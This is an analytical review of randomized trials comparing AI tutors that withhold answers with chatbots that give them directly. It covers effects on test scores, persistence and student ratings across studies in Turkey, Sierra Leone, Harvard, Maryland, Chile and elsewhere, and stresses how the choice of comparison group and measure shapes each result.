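Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of the 435 messages students sent to the chatbot as requests for an explanation ("easy definition and understanding of crispr") and about 10% as requests for a draft. Students who mostly had the AI do the writing handed in essays 0.54 SD better than those of the group without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, their advantage was 0.02 SD. Their advantage on the fact tests shrank less, from 0.33 SD on the first to 0.19 SD on the second, though the second figure could be due to chance.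 For students who mostly asked for explanations, the advantage on the fact tests fell from 0.44 to 0.29 SD. These comparisons are rough because students chose how to use the AI and only about two dozen of them mainly had it write.

The laboratory also removed the main temptation students face at home, which is to stop working once AI has finished the essay in two minutes. Students in both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, and those with AI used some of the time they saved on drafting to read and search. Contractor and Reyes therefore caution that their estimates are for learning per unit of time and do not imply that wide use of AI would raise learning overall.

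Unlike the students in the two classroom experiments, those who had used AI access here judged its benefit fairly well. They guessed that it had added 3.8 points to their second test score, close to the estimated 5.1. Students without access guessed that it would have added 25 points.

### Two trials in which hints did not win

Unlike those two experiments, the one in *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context* (Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes) included a hint-based tutor. Fifty people watched a video on nuclear safety protocols, took a test, worked through questions with one of three systems, and took another test immediately afterwards. The first system was an unrestricted chatbot, and the second was a Socratic chatbot that gave hints but not final answers. The third, which was not a chatbot, adjusted the difficulty of its questions based on brain signals from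 a headband. The unrestricted chatbot group improved over 0.8 SD more than either of the other groups.

With fewer than 20 people per group, an estimate that large is probably exaggerated. But few studies compare the two tutor designs directly, and this result clearly counts against withholding answers. Most people with the unrestricted chatbot retrieved answers, while those with the Socratic version reasoned through the hints at first but gradually disengaged. The researchers attribute the unrestricted chatbot's success to the immediate test and doubt that it reflects deeper learning, but they gave no later test, so this is a guess. A simpler explanation is that the questions were mostly factual. People who missed a safety rule in the video cannot work it out from a leading question, but they can repeat it on a test minutes after seeing it.

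In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi randomly assigned 122 teenagers to do school exercises with either a Socratic chatbot or one that answered directly. The Socratic group interacted more with its chatbot but did not score significantly higher, and a larger share of that group found the chatbot less helpful. According to EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets the classroom* (2025), the students, who came from schools in Brussels and Seville, struggled to apply what they had learned to new contexts once they no longer had the chatbot.

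With about 60 students per group, a trial like this would usually miss any difference smaller than half an SD. Blasco and Charisi's result is therefore compatible with a benefit as large as GPT Tutor's over GPT Base in Turkey, or with a loss. The engagement finding is more useful because it shows how the choice of measure could mislead a company. The Socratic chatbot would have seemed the better product by message count and the worse one by students' opinions of whether it helped, and neither measure matched the test scores.

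### Performance and giving up after the AI disappears

Bastani and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of copying from the effect of GPT-4's mistakes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, with 1,222 American adults, that largely eliminated chatbot mistakes. The researchers gave some people a chatbot running GPT-5, took it away without warning, and tested everyone on three more problems. In the math experiments, they loaded the chatbot with the correct solution to each problem, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

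In the first experiment, which used fractions, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 73% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left the comparison group with the stronger people.

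Liu and colleagues noticed this and repeated the experiment, screening people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. Among the 585 who remained, those who had lost the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. That is a loss of 0.19 SD, the same as the main estimate for GPT Base in Turkey. The chatbot had the right solutions this time, so wrong answers are unlikely to explain the loss, which strengthens the case that copying itself reduces learning. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension with 168 people, those who had lost the AI scored 76%, compared with 89% for the others.

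The evidence that people give up more easily is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the corrected fractions experiment, people who lost access to the AI skipped 10% of problems and people who never had it skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reading experiment did find a clear difference (8% against 1%), but the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip. Participants faced no penalty for skipping, so students in a graded exam would have more reason to keep trying. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts longer than three questions.

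After the corrected fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people with AI how they had used it:

| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |
| No AI available (comparison group) | – | 77% |

Liu and colleagues warn against reading these differences as effects of answers and hints, because people chose how to use the AI. The results therefore don't establish that hints brought people back to the level of the comparison group, as GPT Tutor did. People who chose not to use the AI had no more AI help than the comparison group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the problems. Most of that gap presumably reflects the kind of people who choose not to use an AI that would give them the answers. The gap between hint-seekers and answer-seekers is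 11 percentage points, so the same kind of selection could account for all of it. The groups did about equally well on three easy screening problems, but those are a poor measure of who is good at hard ones.

### Socratic help after a mistake

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) randomized the type of help given to 400 American adults, recruited online, who could not write an equation for a fence with one side missing. The participants got three practice problems about other fences. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

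Everyone had to sketch the yard and submit an equation before getting any help. One group then saw only the correct equation. A second also saw a prewritten explanation and a diagram. A third saw all of this and, after a mistake, a few sentences about that mistake from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which asked guiding questions and withheld the equation until the person produced it or the tutor had replied six times. One person began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate changed it, then whether the gate took up the entire side, and the person arrived at the right equation. The tutor led people to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors.

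The researchers varied the help that participants received after an attempt. No participant could see a solution before trying, so none had an ordinary answer-giving tutor.

| | Correct answer only | Standard explanation | Personalized explanation | Socratic tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice time (minutes) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Score on harder versions of the practice problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
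| Points scored per minute of practice | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Perceived cost (six-point scale) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| "Prepared me well" (six-point scale) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The Socratic group scored 9 points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups on a test right after practice. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit before collecting the data, so they are very unlikely to have searched for this result. But the difference is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is partly due to the low scores of the personalized explanation group. The Socratic group scored 6 points higher than the standard explanation group, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 people per group. It also had no detectable advantage on a problem about a missing side or on one that combined several features.

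Points per minute are the test score divided by practice time, and the Socratic tutor has the lowest figure. The scores partly reflect what some people could already do before practice, but all four groups started from similarly low scores. Longer sessions also usually look worse by this measure, since the first few minutes of practice tend to teach the most. A better measure compares the extra points with the extra time. The Socratic group spent 6.2 minutes longer than the explanation groups and scored 9 points more, or about 1.4 points per extra minute.

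That is a low threshold for ordinary practice to meet. The group that saw only correct answers took about 2.3 minutes per problem, so it could have done nearly three more problems in the time the Socratic group spent. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the groups at equal time, but they expect the Socratic tutor would still work better for people with many gaps in their knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether the questions helped or people just benefited from spending longer on the problems.

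The researchers had also predicted that people would find the Socratic session more draining and effortful. It took nearly twice as long, but people rated it less draining and effortful than the explanation groups rated theirs (by 0.38 SD), and also less frustrating and more interesting. The difference in how draining and effortful the sessions felt was larger for people who started out knowing less. This is a much better reception than the Socratic chatbot got in Brussels and Seville. The tutor's success rate may explain it, as may the six-reply limit, which meant nobody stayed stuck for long. Participants were also earning a fixed payment and had no assignment due. The ratings come only from people who finished the session, so they exclude anyone who quit in annoyance.

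However, the Socratic group believed more strongly than the explanation groups that the session had prepared them well. The gap was 0.52 SD, about twice the group's advantage on the test. People who got personalized explanations rated the feedback slightly more helpful than people who got standard ones (4.8 against 4.4), but scored 6 points lower. Neither difference is quite significant. Still, a company could conclude from ratings like these that personalized explanations teach more.

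### When open help teaches and when it doesn't

The type of task seems to matter most. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments on AI and learning, and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner. Liu and colleagues found a loss in reading too, so the difference between math and reading does not fully explain the results. Their participants answered comprehension questions with the chatbot open and could ask it for each answer, whereas the students in Berlin had a text but no questions to answer.

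It also matters whether the test requires the same information the chatbot supplied. Someone who has been told a nuclear safety rule can answer a question about that rule, but being told that x is 2 or 3 doesn't help with the next equation. This would explain why retrieving answers worked for Clin Deffarges and colleagues' participants and failed for people practicing fractions.

When students can ask a chatbot for either solutions or explanations, some students' gains can offset others' losses, leaving no average effect. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no overall effect of chatbot access in two laboratory experiments on learning to code. In exploratory analyses, students who had the chatbot write their solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well. Students who asked for explanations understood the topics better but covered no more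 of them.

The findings on prior knowledge conflict. Lehmann and colleagues found that chatbots helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students in the bottom quarter of admissions test scores gained 0.06 SD, compared with 0.40 SD in the third quarter. But in Berlin, the gains were concentrated among students who had done badly on an earlier economics test. General ability is different from knowledge of the topic, so open help may be best for capable students who are new to a subject. That would not explain the coding result, and all of these subgroups are small. Self-control may matter just as much. Students in Berlin who said they rarely procrastinate gained 0.35 SD from the chatbot, while the gain for habitual procrastinators was smaller and could be zero.

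Requiring students to attempt a problem before getting help is probably a good idea, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments changed only that requirement. Asher and colleagues' participants scored 15% on the missing-side problem before practice and 64% on a similar one afterwards, with no detectable difference between those who had a Socratic tutor and those who just saw the correct answers. Some of that rise may come from people taking more care the second time. Even so, showing the answer seems far less harmful after an attempt than before one.

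Guidance can also take forms other than withholding answers. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), construction engineering students reviewed slides with a chatbot, either however they liked or by following a five-step method for questioning it. The five-step group's gain was the largest of the estimates that Contractor and Reyes collected, and the other group's was small, but each group had only 37 people. Similarly, in *Beyond Access* (2026), undergraduate statistics students with a guided chatbot had the highest average on all three quizzes taken without help. On the last quiz, they scored 16 points higher than students with an unrestricted chatbot, with an interval from about zero to 33. The guided students had no consistent advantage during practice.

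The delay between practice and test is the least studied condition, because most of these tests came within minutes of practice. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with a more elaborate learning system and found that the system's lead shrank from 7 points right after the session to 4 points four weeks later. For facts, the best evidence so far suggests that students don't quickly forget the answers a chatbot gives them, since most of the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured was still there after a week. Many teachers suspect that students do forget them quickly, and Clin Deffarges and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why their unrestricted chatbot did better. For procedures, none of these studies tested students a month after they practiced with an accurate answer-giving tutor, a hint-based tutor or no AI.

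## Trials of hint-based tutors that had no answer-giving group

Many trials of hint-based tutors compare them with ordinary study, a class, a prewritten hint or a human tutor. These trials can show whether students learn more with the tutor than with the alternative, which is often what a school wants to know, but they can't show whether withholding the answer caused the difference.

The Berlin and Turkish experiments show that guessing how an answer-giving group would have scored can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the effect of withholding answers. If the helpful Berlin chatbot had been a hint-based tutor, many people would have credited the hints. Without the GPT Base group, the obvious conclusion from the Turkish experiment would have been that withholding answers made no difference.

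### A physics tutor at Harvard

In fall 2023, the Harvard physicists Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues had 194 students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in class. One group began in class and the other with the tutor, and they swapped the following week. Every student learned both ways, so differences in ability between the groups matter much less than usual.

Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports a preliminary analysis in which students averaged 4.4 on a short test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The learning gain was reportedly about twice as large with the tutor, which implies that students averaged about 2.8 beforehand and gained about 1.6 with the tutor and 0.8 in class. Students also reported feeling more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

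According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the tutor had the correct solutions and the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. It was instructed to keep replies to a few sentences, give away only one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. So the tutor did eventually give answers, and was much less strict than a Socratic tutor.

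The comparison group had a good class, in which students worked through problems with their peers, got feedback from the instructor, and heard direct explanations only after struggling for a while. It is impressive that the tutor did better. But students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, and the researchers believe that pacing and personal feedback gave it the advantage. Neither depends on withholding answers. For example, a chatbot that explained every solution in full would also have let students slow down or skip ahead.

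The experiment covered only two lessons, with a test at the end of each, so it gives little evidence of what students remembered by the final exam. Staff also supervised the at-home sessions over Zoom. Without supervision, Harvard students might have used the tutor less diligently or not at all.

### A model, a human tutor and a prewritten hint

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The students used Eedi, an online math platform, in their regular lessons. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get prewritten hints after a mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. Each time a student in the second group needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching.

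For example, a question might ask for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2, and a student might pick 0 after taking −4 × −2 to be −8. The prewritten hint would be a short message about that mistake. LearnLM had the question, the student's answer, the likely misconception, and instructions to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer. It might have asked what −4 times −2 is. The student would then retry the question, whose correct answer is 16, and later move on to a new topic that builds on the last one.

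| | LearnLM, supervised | Human tutor | Prewritten hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the second try | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| Solved at least one question on the topic after help | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

The bottom row is the best measure of learning, since students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. It shows a much smaller advantage for tutoring than the top row. LearnLM led prewritten hints by 28 points on the second try and by 10 points on the next unit. A student who has just discussed a question with a tutor and has three options left should usually get it right, so the top row partly measures how much of the answer the tutor revealed.

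The evidence that LearnLM beat prewritten hints is fairly strong, but its 5.5-point lead over human tutors could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. That interval may also be too narrow, because the one for prewritten hints is about as narrow as if 2,400 different students had answered one question each, and that group had only 91 students.

All the students got help that did not include the answer, at least when the tutors followed their usual practice. The prewritten hints were designed to make students reflect on their misconception. The trial therefore compared a conversation with a single message, and two kinds of tutor with each other, but did not test whether hints are better than answers.

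Seventeen experienced teachers also checked every LearnLM message before it went out, and changed or replaced about a quarter of them. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. The most common reason for a change, in 44% of cases (about one in nine of all drafts), was to adjust the pace so that students would not become exasperated. One teacher described LearnLM drafting messages to "dig a little deeper" after a student had found the answer and just wanted to leave. Without supervision, LearnLM might have taught less well, or more students might have quit.

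Students saw the same screen whether they had a human tutor or a supervised model, so a general liking or dislike of AI can't explain the results. A survey afterwards got only 27 responses, too few to establish a preference. Students who had tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5, and students who had prewritten hints rated the hints 3.6.

### Study modes against ordinary study

*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. OpenAI assigned students to one of two versions of study mode or to a comparison group that used Google Search, with AI summaries turned off, and YouTube. Sessions were supposed to last 40 minutes, but not all students used study mode for that long.

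In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group, and the two versions did about equally well. In neuroscience, their scores were slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI says technical problems reduced study time for some students in the neuroscience part. Both results are intention-to-treat estimates, so they include students who had trouble getting started.

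OpenAI's 15% gain is hard to compare with other results without knowing how widely scores varied, and it could be a modest effect or a fairly large one. In Turkey, a 17% difference in exam scores equaled 0.19 SD, but in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a 12% difference on the first test equaled 0.27 SD.

Students in the comparison group could find explanations on the web, but they had to search for them and could not ask follow-up questions. Ordinary ChatGPT would have removed both difficulties. Study mode is a setting in ChatGPT, so a comparison with ordinary ChatGPT could have helped students decide whether to turn it on. The trial instead gives them a reason to use study mode rather than YouTube, at least for microeconomics.

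Google ran a larger and longer trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 math classes (*Teaching with Gemini*, LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026). Google asked the teachers of some classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, 12 hours in total. The other classes continued with their regular lessons, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*.

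Guided Learning raised math scores by 0.258 SD. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the effect could be very small or very large. This is an intention-to-treat estimate, and 69% of the students assigned to Guided Learning used it, a high share for educational software.

Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* converts the gain of 0.258 SD into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The number of years is large mostly because students typically progress so little. By this conversion, a typical year is worth only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD. The same gain would equal much less time in a school system where students learn faster.

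Google also reports that over 90% of the conversations were about understanding concepts and not only about getting answers. This may be because Guided Learning discouraged requests for answers, because teachers were in the room, or because students had no homework to finish with it. The regular classes had no chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of everything else Gemini provided, such as instant feedback for every student.

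### AI added to software that already worked

The NUMI experiment had a more demanding comparison group, which used the same software without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports this test of NUMI, a math practice platform, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County Schools, a US district. The researchers randomized whether students had an AI tutor, whether they had to show mastery before moving on, and which of two math topics they practiced. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish experiment.

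The students took a test one week later. That delay and the trial's size make it a better test of lasting learning than most. The AI also had to improve on software that researchers had designed to teach math, which is harder than improving on something useless.

During practice, students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more likely to answer those questions correctly. The AI helped most after a mistake. Students were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to return to a correct answer, though they spent more time on the question. Because the tutor was available during practice, these results don't show whether students could solve the problems alone.

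The mastery rule led more students to get three answers right in a row but did not by itself improve test scores a week later. Combining the AI with the mastery rule produced the best test result, but that result was only marginally significant and was concentrated in material that students had practiced in the first exercise. The trial had two versions of the software, two progression rules, two topics, and both practiced and unpracticed material, so a single marginal result is weak evidence of a benefit.

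A student who gets immediate feedback from ordinary software already has one of the main things an AI tutor offers, so a conversation should add less for that student than for one who has to wait for a teacher. These results therefore don't show that NUMI's AI was a worse tutor than Gemini in Sierra Leone.

### A tutor that lowered grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland trial seems to contradict all of these results. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a fall 2025 test of a study assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor chose. The trial included 2,379 students and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the assistant.

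When the researchers compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with access to the assistant. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD (p between 0.05 and 0.10). Participation in online activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower in sections of the same course. Students also visited the course site on fewer days (0.51 SD) and viewed fewer pages (0.37 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

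Instructors could choose between a direct mode, which gave the correct answer immediately, and a tutoring mode, which guided students toward it. Direct mode was the default, and only two instructors had tutoring mode on at the end of the term, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Bartanen's *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). That is far too few for a useful comparison of the modes, especially since the instructors chose the mode themselves. Liu, Sweet and colleagues caution that their findings don't establish the effects of tutoring with more guidance.

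The Maryland trial therefore mostly compared an answer-giving assistant with no assistant. About 73.8% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The 73.8% includes questions about when an assignment was due and requests to explain a concept, so it does not measure copying. Google might have classed some of those explanations as building conceptual understanding, so its 90% and Maryland's 73.8% may differ less than they appear to.

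The loss from GPT Base in Turkey is evidence against giving answers, but the usage figures make it very difficult to read the Maryland loss the same way. Only about 15% of students with access used the assistant at all, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the entire loss of 0.37 SD came from that 15%, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. A drop that large is implausible when many of them used the assistant only once.

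The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports that the findings held for students who had access to the tool but did not use it, so something other than the chatbot's answers must account for most of the difference. Instructors with the assistant may have changed how they taught, or students may have felt less need to take part when help was available. Students who used the assistant were more likely than others in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. That might explain a small part of the loss among users, but not a loss among students who never used it.

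A simpler explanation is that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 15 professors had the assistant and 15 did not. With so few professors, one or two strict graders can shift the results. Final grades are also not a test of unassisted work, because they include homework and reflect each instructor's standards. Online participation depends even more on the instructor, because students can only take part in the quizzes and discussions that are posted. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that one could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low usage alone.

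The university has not treated the trial as proof of harm. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, said "We don't have clear findings from the study" and is holding off on a wider release (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). Students in both groups could also use other chatbots, so the trial did not compare the tutor with having no AI at all.

A newer trial handled some of these problems better. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers compared each class with its own earlier results, so an instructor who had always set hard exams would not distort the estimate. They also used assessments on which students could not use AI, typically supervised pen-and-paper exams. Instructors had designed the AI for their own teaching, whereas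 most instructors at Maryland left a ready-made assistant on its default setting. The tools were not necessarily hint-based, so the result is evidence for careful design in general, not for hints over answers.

### The same chatbot, used differently

Two experiments in Chile came closer to testing the effect of withholding answers, though they varied the emails students received, not the chatbot. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that an economist at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez built for an econometrics course, using ten semesters of notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. All students could use it because university rules did not allow the researcher to restrict access.

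Before the midterm, Gallegos sent a random third of students three messages encouraging them to use the chatbot. The share who had used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%. Midterm grades rose by only 0.05 SD, which could be due to chance. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized students again and sent about half of them three messages on how to learn with the chatbot. The messages suggested asking it for step-by-step reasoning, having it write practice questions and give feedback, and checking its answers.

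The guidance raised final exam grades by 0.22 SD (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41) and the pass rate by 13 percentage points, from 65%. These figures include everyone who received the messages, whether or not they followed them. In the comparison group, 35% also reported seeing the advice, often because a classmate had shared it, so the effect of reading it may be larger.

The study's title suggests that guidance did better than encouragement, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that guidance helped. The 95% interval for the effect of encouragement on the midterm runs from −0.17 to 0.28 SD, which includes the gain from guidance. The two estimates differ by 0.17 SD, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference would be if they were independent. The estimates also come from different exams, and the final mattered more to students because they had to pass the course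 to continue to the master's stage.

The business students gained about 0.40 SD on the written-answer part of the final exam and 0.06 SD on the multiple-choice part. One would expect this difference if the messages had led students to practice reasoning through problems. In the Chinese experiment, guided discovery improved both kinds of answer, so the type of question does not reliably predict where guidance will help.

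Even so, besides affecting whether students asked for answers, the emails made them more likely to use the chatbot at all, and students who received the emails used it about 1.2 times more on average. Some may have studied more because the three emails reminded them of the exam. The share who described their use as close to tutoring rose by 10 points, from 62%. But the survey was handed out with the exam, and students who had just been told to use the chatbot like a tutor had a reason to say they did.

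Both sets of emails raised the share of students who used the chatbot by 11 percentage points and the number of uses by about 1.2, so a company that tracked only usage as a sign of approval would have considered them equally successful. But encouragement had no clear effect on how useful students found the chatbot, while guidance raised its average rating from 3.9 to 5.4 out of 10. Students gave those ratings before starting the exam, so they weren't simply reacting to how it had gone.

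In this course, advising students to use a chatbot more like a tutor raised both their ratings of the chatbot and their exam scores. This suggests that students don't always resent having to do more of the work. But they could still ask for a full solution at any time, which a strict hint-based tutor would not have allowed.

### How much the comparison group matters

The Eedi trial most clearly shows how the comparison group can change a result. On the same question, LearnLM's advantage was 10 points over a prewritten hint and 5.5 points over a human tutor, and Google could truthfully have reported either figure as LearnLM's benefit.

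The same problem makes it risky to rank tutors by results from different trials:

| Trial | What the comparison group had | When students took the test | Result with the hint-based or AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Learning in Sierra Leone | Regular lessons | After an eight-week program | 0.26 SD higher |
| OpenAI's study mode | Web search and YouTube | After a study session | About 15% higher in one subject, no clear difference in the other |
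| Harvard physics | A class with group problem-solving | At the end of the lesson | 4.4 against 3.6 |
| LearnLM on Eedi | Prewritten hints | On the next unit | 10 points higher |
| LearnLM on Eedi | Human tutors | On the next unit | 5.5 points higher, possibly by chance |
| NUMI | The same practice software without AI | One week later | Marginal gain on some practiced material, with the mastery rule |

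A tutor has less room to improve on a good alternative than on a poor one. The results fit that pattern for NUMI and for GPT Tutor in Turkey, where the students without AI were also well prepared. The Harvard result does not, because the tutor did much better than a good class. The short delay and students' ability to set their own pace with the tutor may explain some of that difference. The trials also differ in subject, age and hours of use, so the comparison group can explain only part of the variation in results.

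*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. It found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning that any difference was within 0.25 SD. That margin is wide for this subject, since it is larger than the GPT Base loss in Turkey and the gain from guidance in Chile. Two tutors could differ by as much as the answer-giving and hint-based tutors did in Turkey and still count as equivalent.

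The least informative studies compare students who use a tutor a lot with students who choose not to. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, a math site with an AI tutor that offers step-by-step help, used by 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But Barshay points out that the more frequent users may just have been more motivated, and might have scored higher even without the tutor.

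Companies that sell study modes could easily add an answer-giving group to their trials. OpenAI could have left study mode off for a third of its students, and Google could have given some classes in Sierra Leone ordinary Gemini. Schools might object to assigning children a version that lowered scores in Turkey. But college students already use ordinary chatbots for most of their courses, so assigning some of them to do so for another 40 minutes would add little risk.

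## What learners say in ratings and surveys

The evidence on whether students dislike hints comes from ratings they give after using a tutor and from surveys about the help they want in general. Students base ratings on a session they remember, but in a survey they have to imagine "hints" or "direct help", and two students may imagine very different tutors. The ratings show that students dislike some hint-based tutors, particularly ones that only ask questions, but not that they dislike hints in general. The surveys contradict each other.

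### Questions against brief explanations

The most direct evidence against Socratic tutors comes from an introductory Python course at a large American university. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave 132 students three programming tasks and randomly assigned each student one of four tutors. All four ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were instructed not to give complete solutions. Two were Socratic and could only ask questions, while the other two gave brief, direct explanations. One tutor of each type had access to the problem and the student's current code, while the other had only the student's messages.

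In one task, students had to fix a function that adds up the numbers around a cell in a 10×10 grid. The function failed near the edges because it tried to read cells outside the grid. A Socratic tutor might ask what happens when the cell is in the last row. A direct tutor might explain that the loop runs past the edge and leave the student to write the bounds check.

| | Direct, sees code | Direct, chat only | Socratic, chat only | Socratic, sees code |
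|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helped me complete the tasks" (out of 5) | 4.27 | 4.16 | 4.12 | 3.53 |
| Messages per problem | 4.1 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| Fully explained the grid bug afterwards | 67% | 61% | 50% | 48% |

The differences in the top row are significant (p = 0.007). Students also rated whether the tutors helped them understand the problems, gave correct information and made the work stressful. The tutors did not differ significantly on any of these ratings.

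The Socratic tutor that could see the code got a low rating, and one student called it "super rigid", but this doesn't mean students dislike questions in general. Students with the other Socratic tutor rated it almost as highly as the direct tutors, even though they had to send about twice as many messages. Students may accept questions from a tutor that can't see the code because it needs the information, but feel that a tutor that can see the mistake and still asks questions is withholding help.

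About 64% of students with direct tutors fully explained the bug, compared with about 49% of those with Socratic tutors (bottom row), a gap that could be due to chance. These results give no sign that students learned more from the unpopular Socratic tutors without realizing it. However, students answered right after the tasks, about a bug they had already fixed, so the question is a weak measure of lasting learning.

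Students earned extra credit for completing the tasks, and 128 of the 132 wrote code that passed every test. Failure on the tasks therefore doesn't explain the low rating, though some students may have felt they succeeded despite the tutor. The analysis excluded students who never used their assigned chatbot. None of the tutors would write the full program, so the experiment didn't measure how students would rate a tutor that gives answers.

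Other ratings suggest that students mainly want hints to tell them what to do next. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), an analysis of AI feedback on programming work, found that students were more likely to rate feedback as highly helpful when it guided their next step, and less likely when it only identified their mistake. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), students in another introductory programming course liked their hint-based tutor and slightly favored it over general chatbots for learning support, but some had trouble turning its hints into a working solution.

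### The robotics students who preferred the other tutor

In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement*, a study by Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), students may have preferred the tutor that taught them less. The researchers randomly assigned students in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, to one of two tutors for three lab sessions. Both tutors ran on GPT-5 and drew on the course materials, including exercise solutions.

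The Socratic tutor responded to requests with open questions, so students had to work on the answer themselves. The prompt-refinement tutor answered only once a request was good enough. If a student typed "fix my code", it pointed out what the message lacked and suggested two better ones, which might name the error or describe what the student had already tried. The student could pick a suggestion or write a new message.

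Students rated the prompt-refinement tutor about 0.5 SD higher for helping them learn and 0.6 SD higher for helping them write useful prompts. They also rated it 0.5 SD higher for solving the task, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The learning results favor the Socratic tutor only in the last session. In that session, its students' scores rose 0.72 SD more than the other students' between a test before the lab and a test after it (95% interval 0.14 to 1.30). However, they had started 0.52 SD lower, so they finished only about 0.20 SD ahead, a difference chance could easily produce with 66 students. A group that scores low on the first test through bad luck also tends to catch up on the next one, whichever tutor it has. The first two sessions showed no clear difference in learning, and in the first one the Socratic group did 0.8 SD worse on the lab tasks themselves.

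A later result is more encouraging for the Socratic tutor. During a three-week project, students could use a version of the chatbot without either kind of tutoring. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor, which suggests that the Socratic tutor had changed some students' habits. Teams with more students who mainly asked such questions scored higher in an oral exam on the theory behind their project than teams with more students who mainly asked for debugging. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so the questions may not have caused the higher scores.

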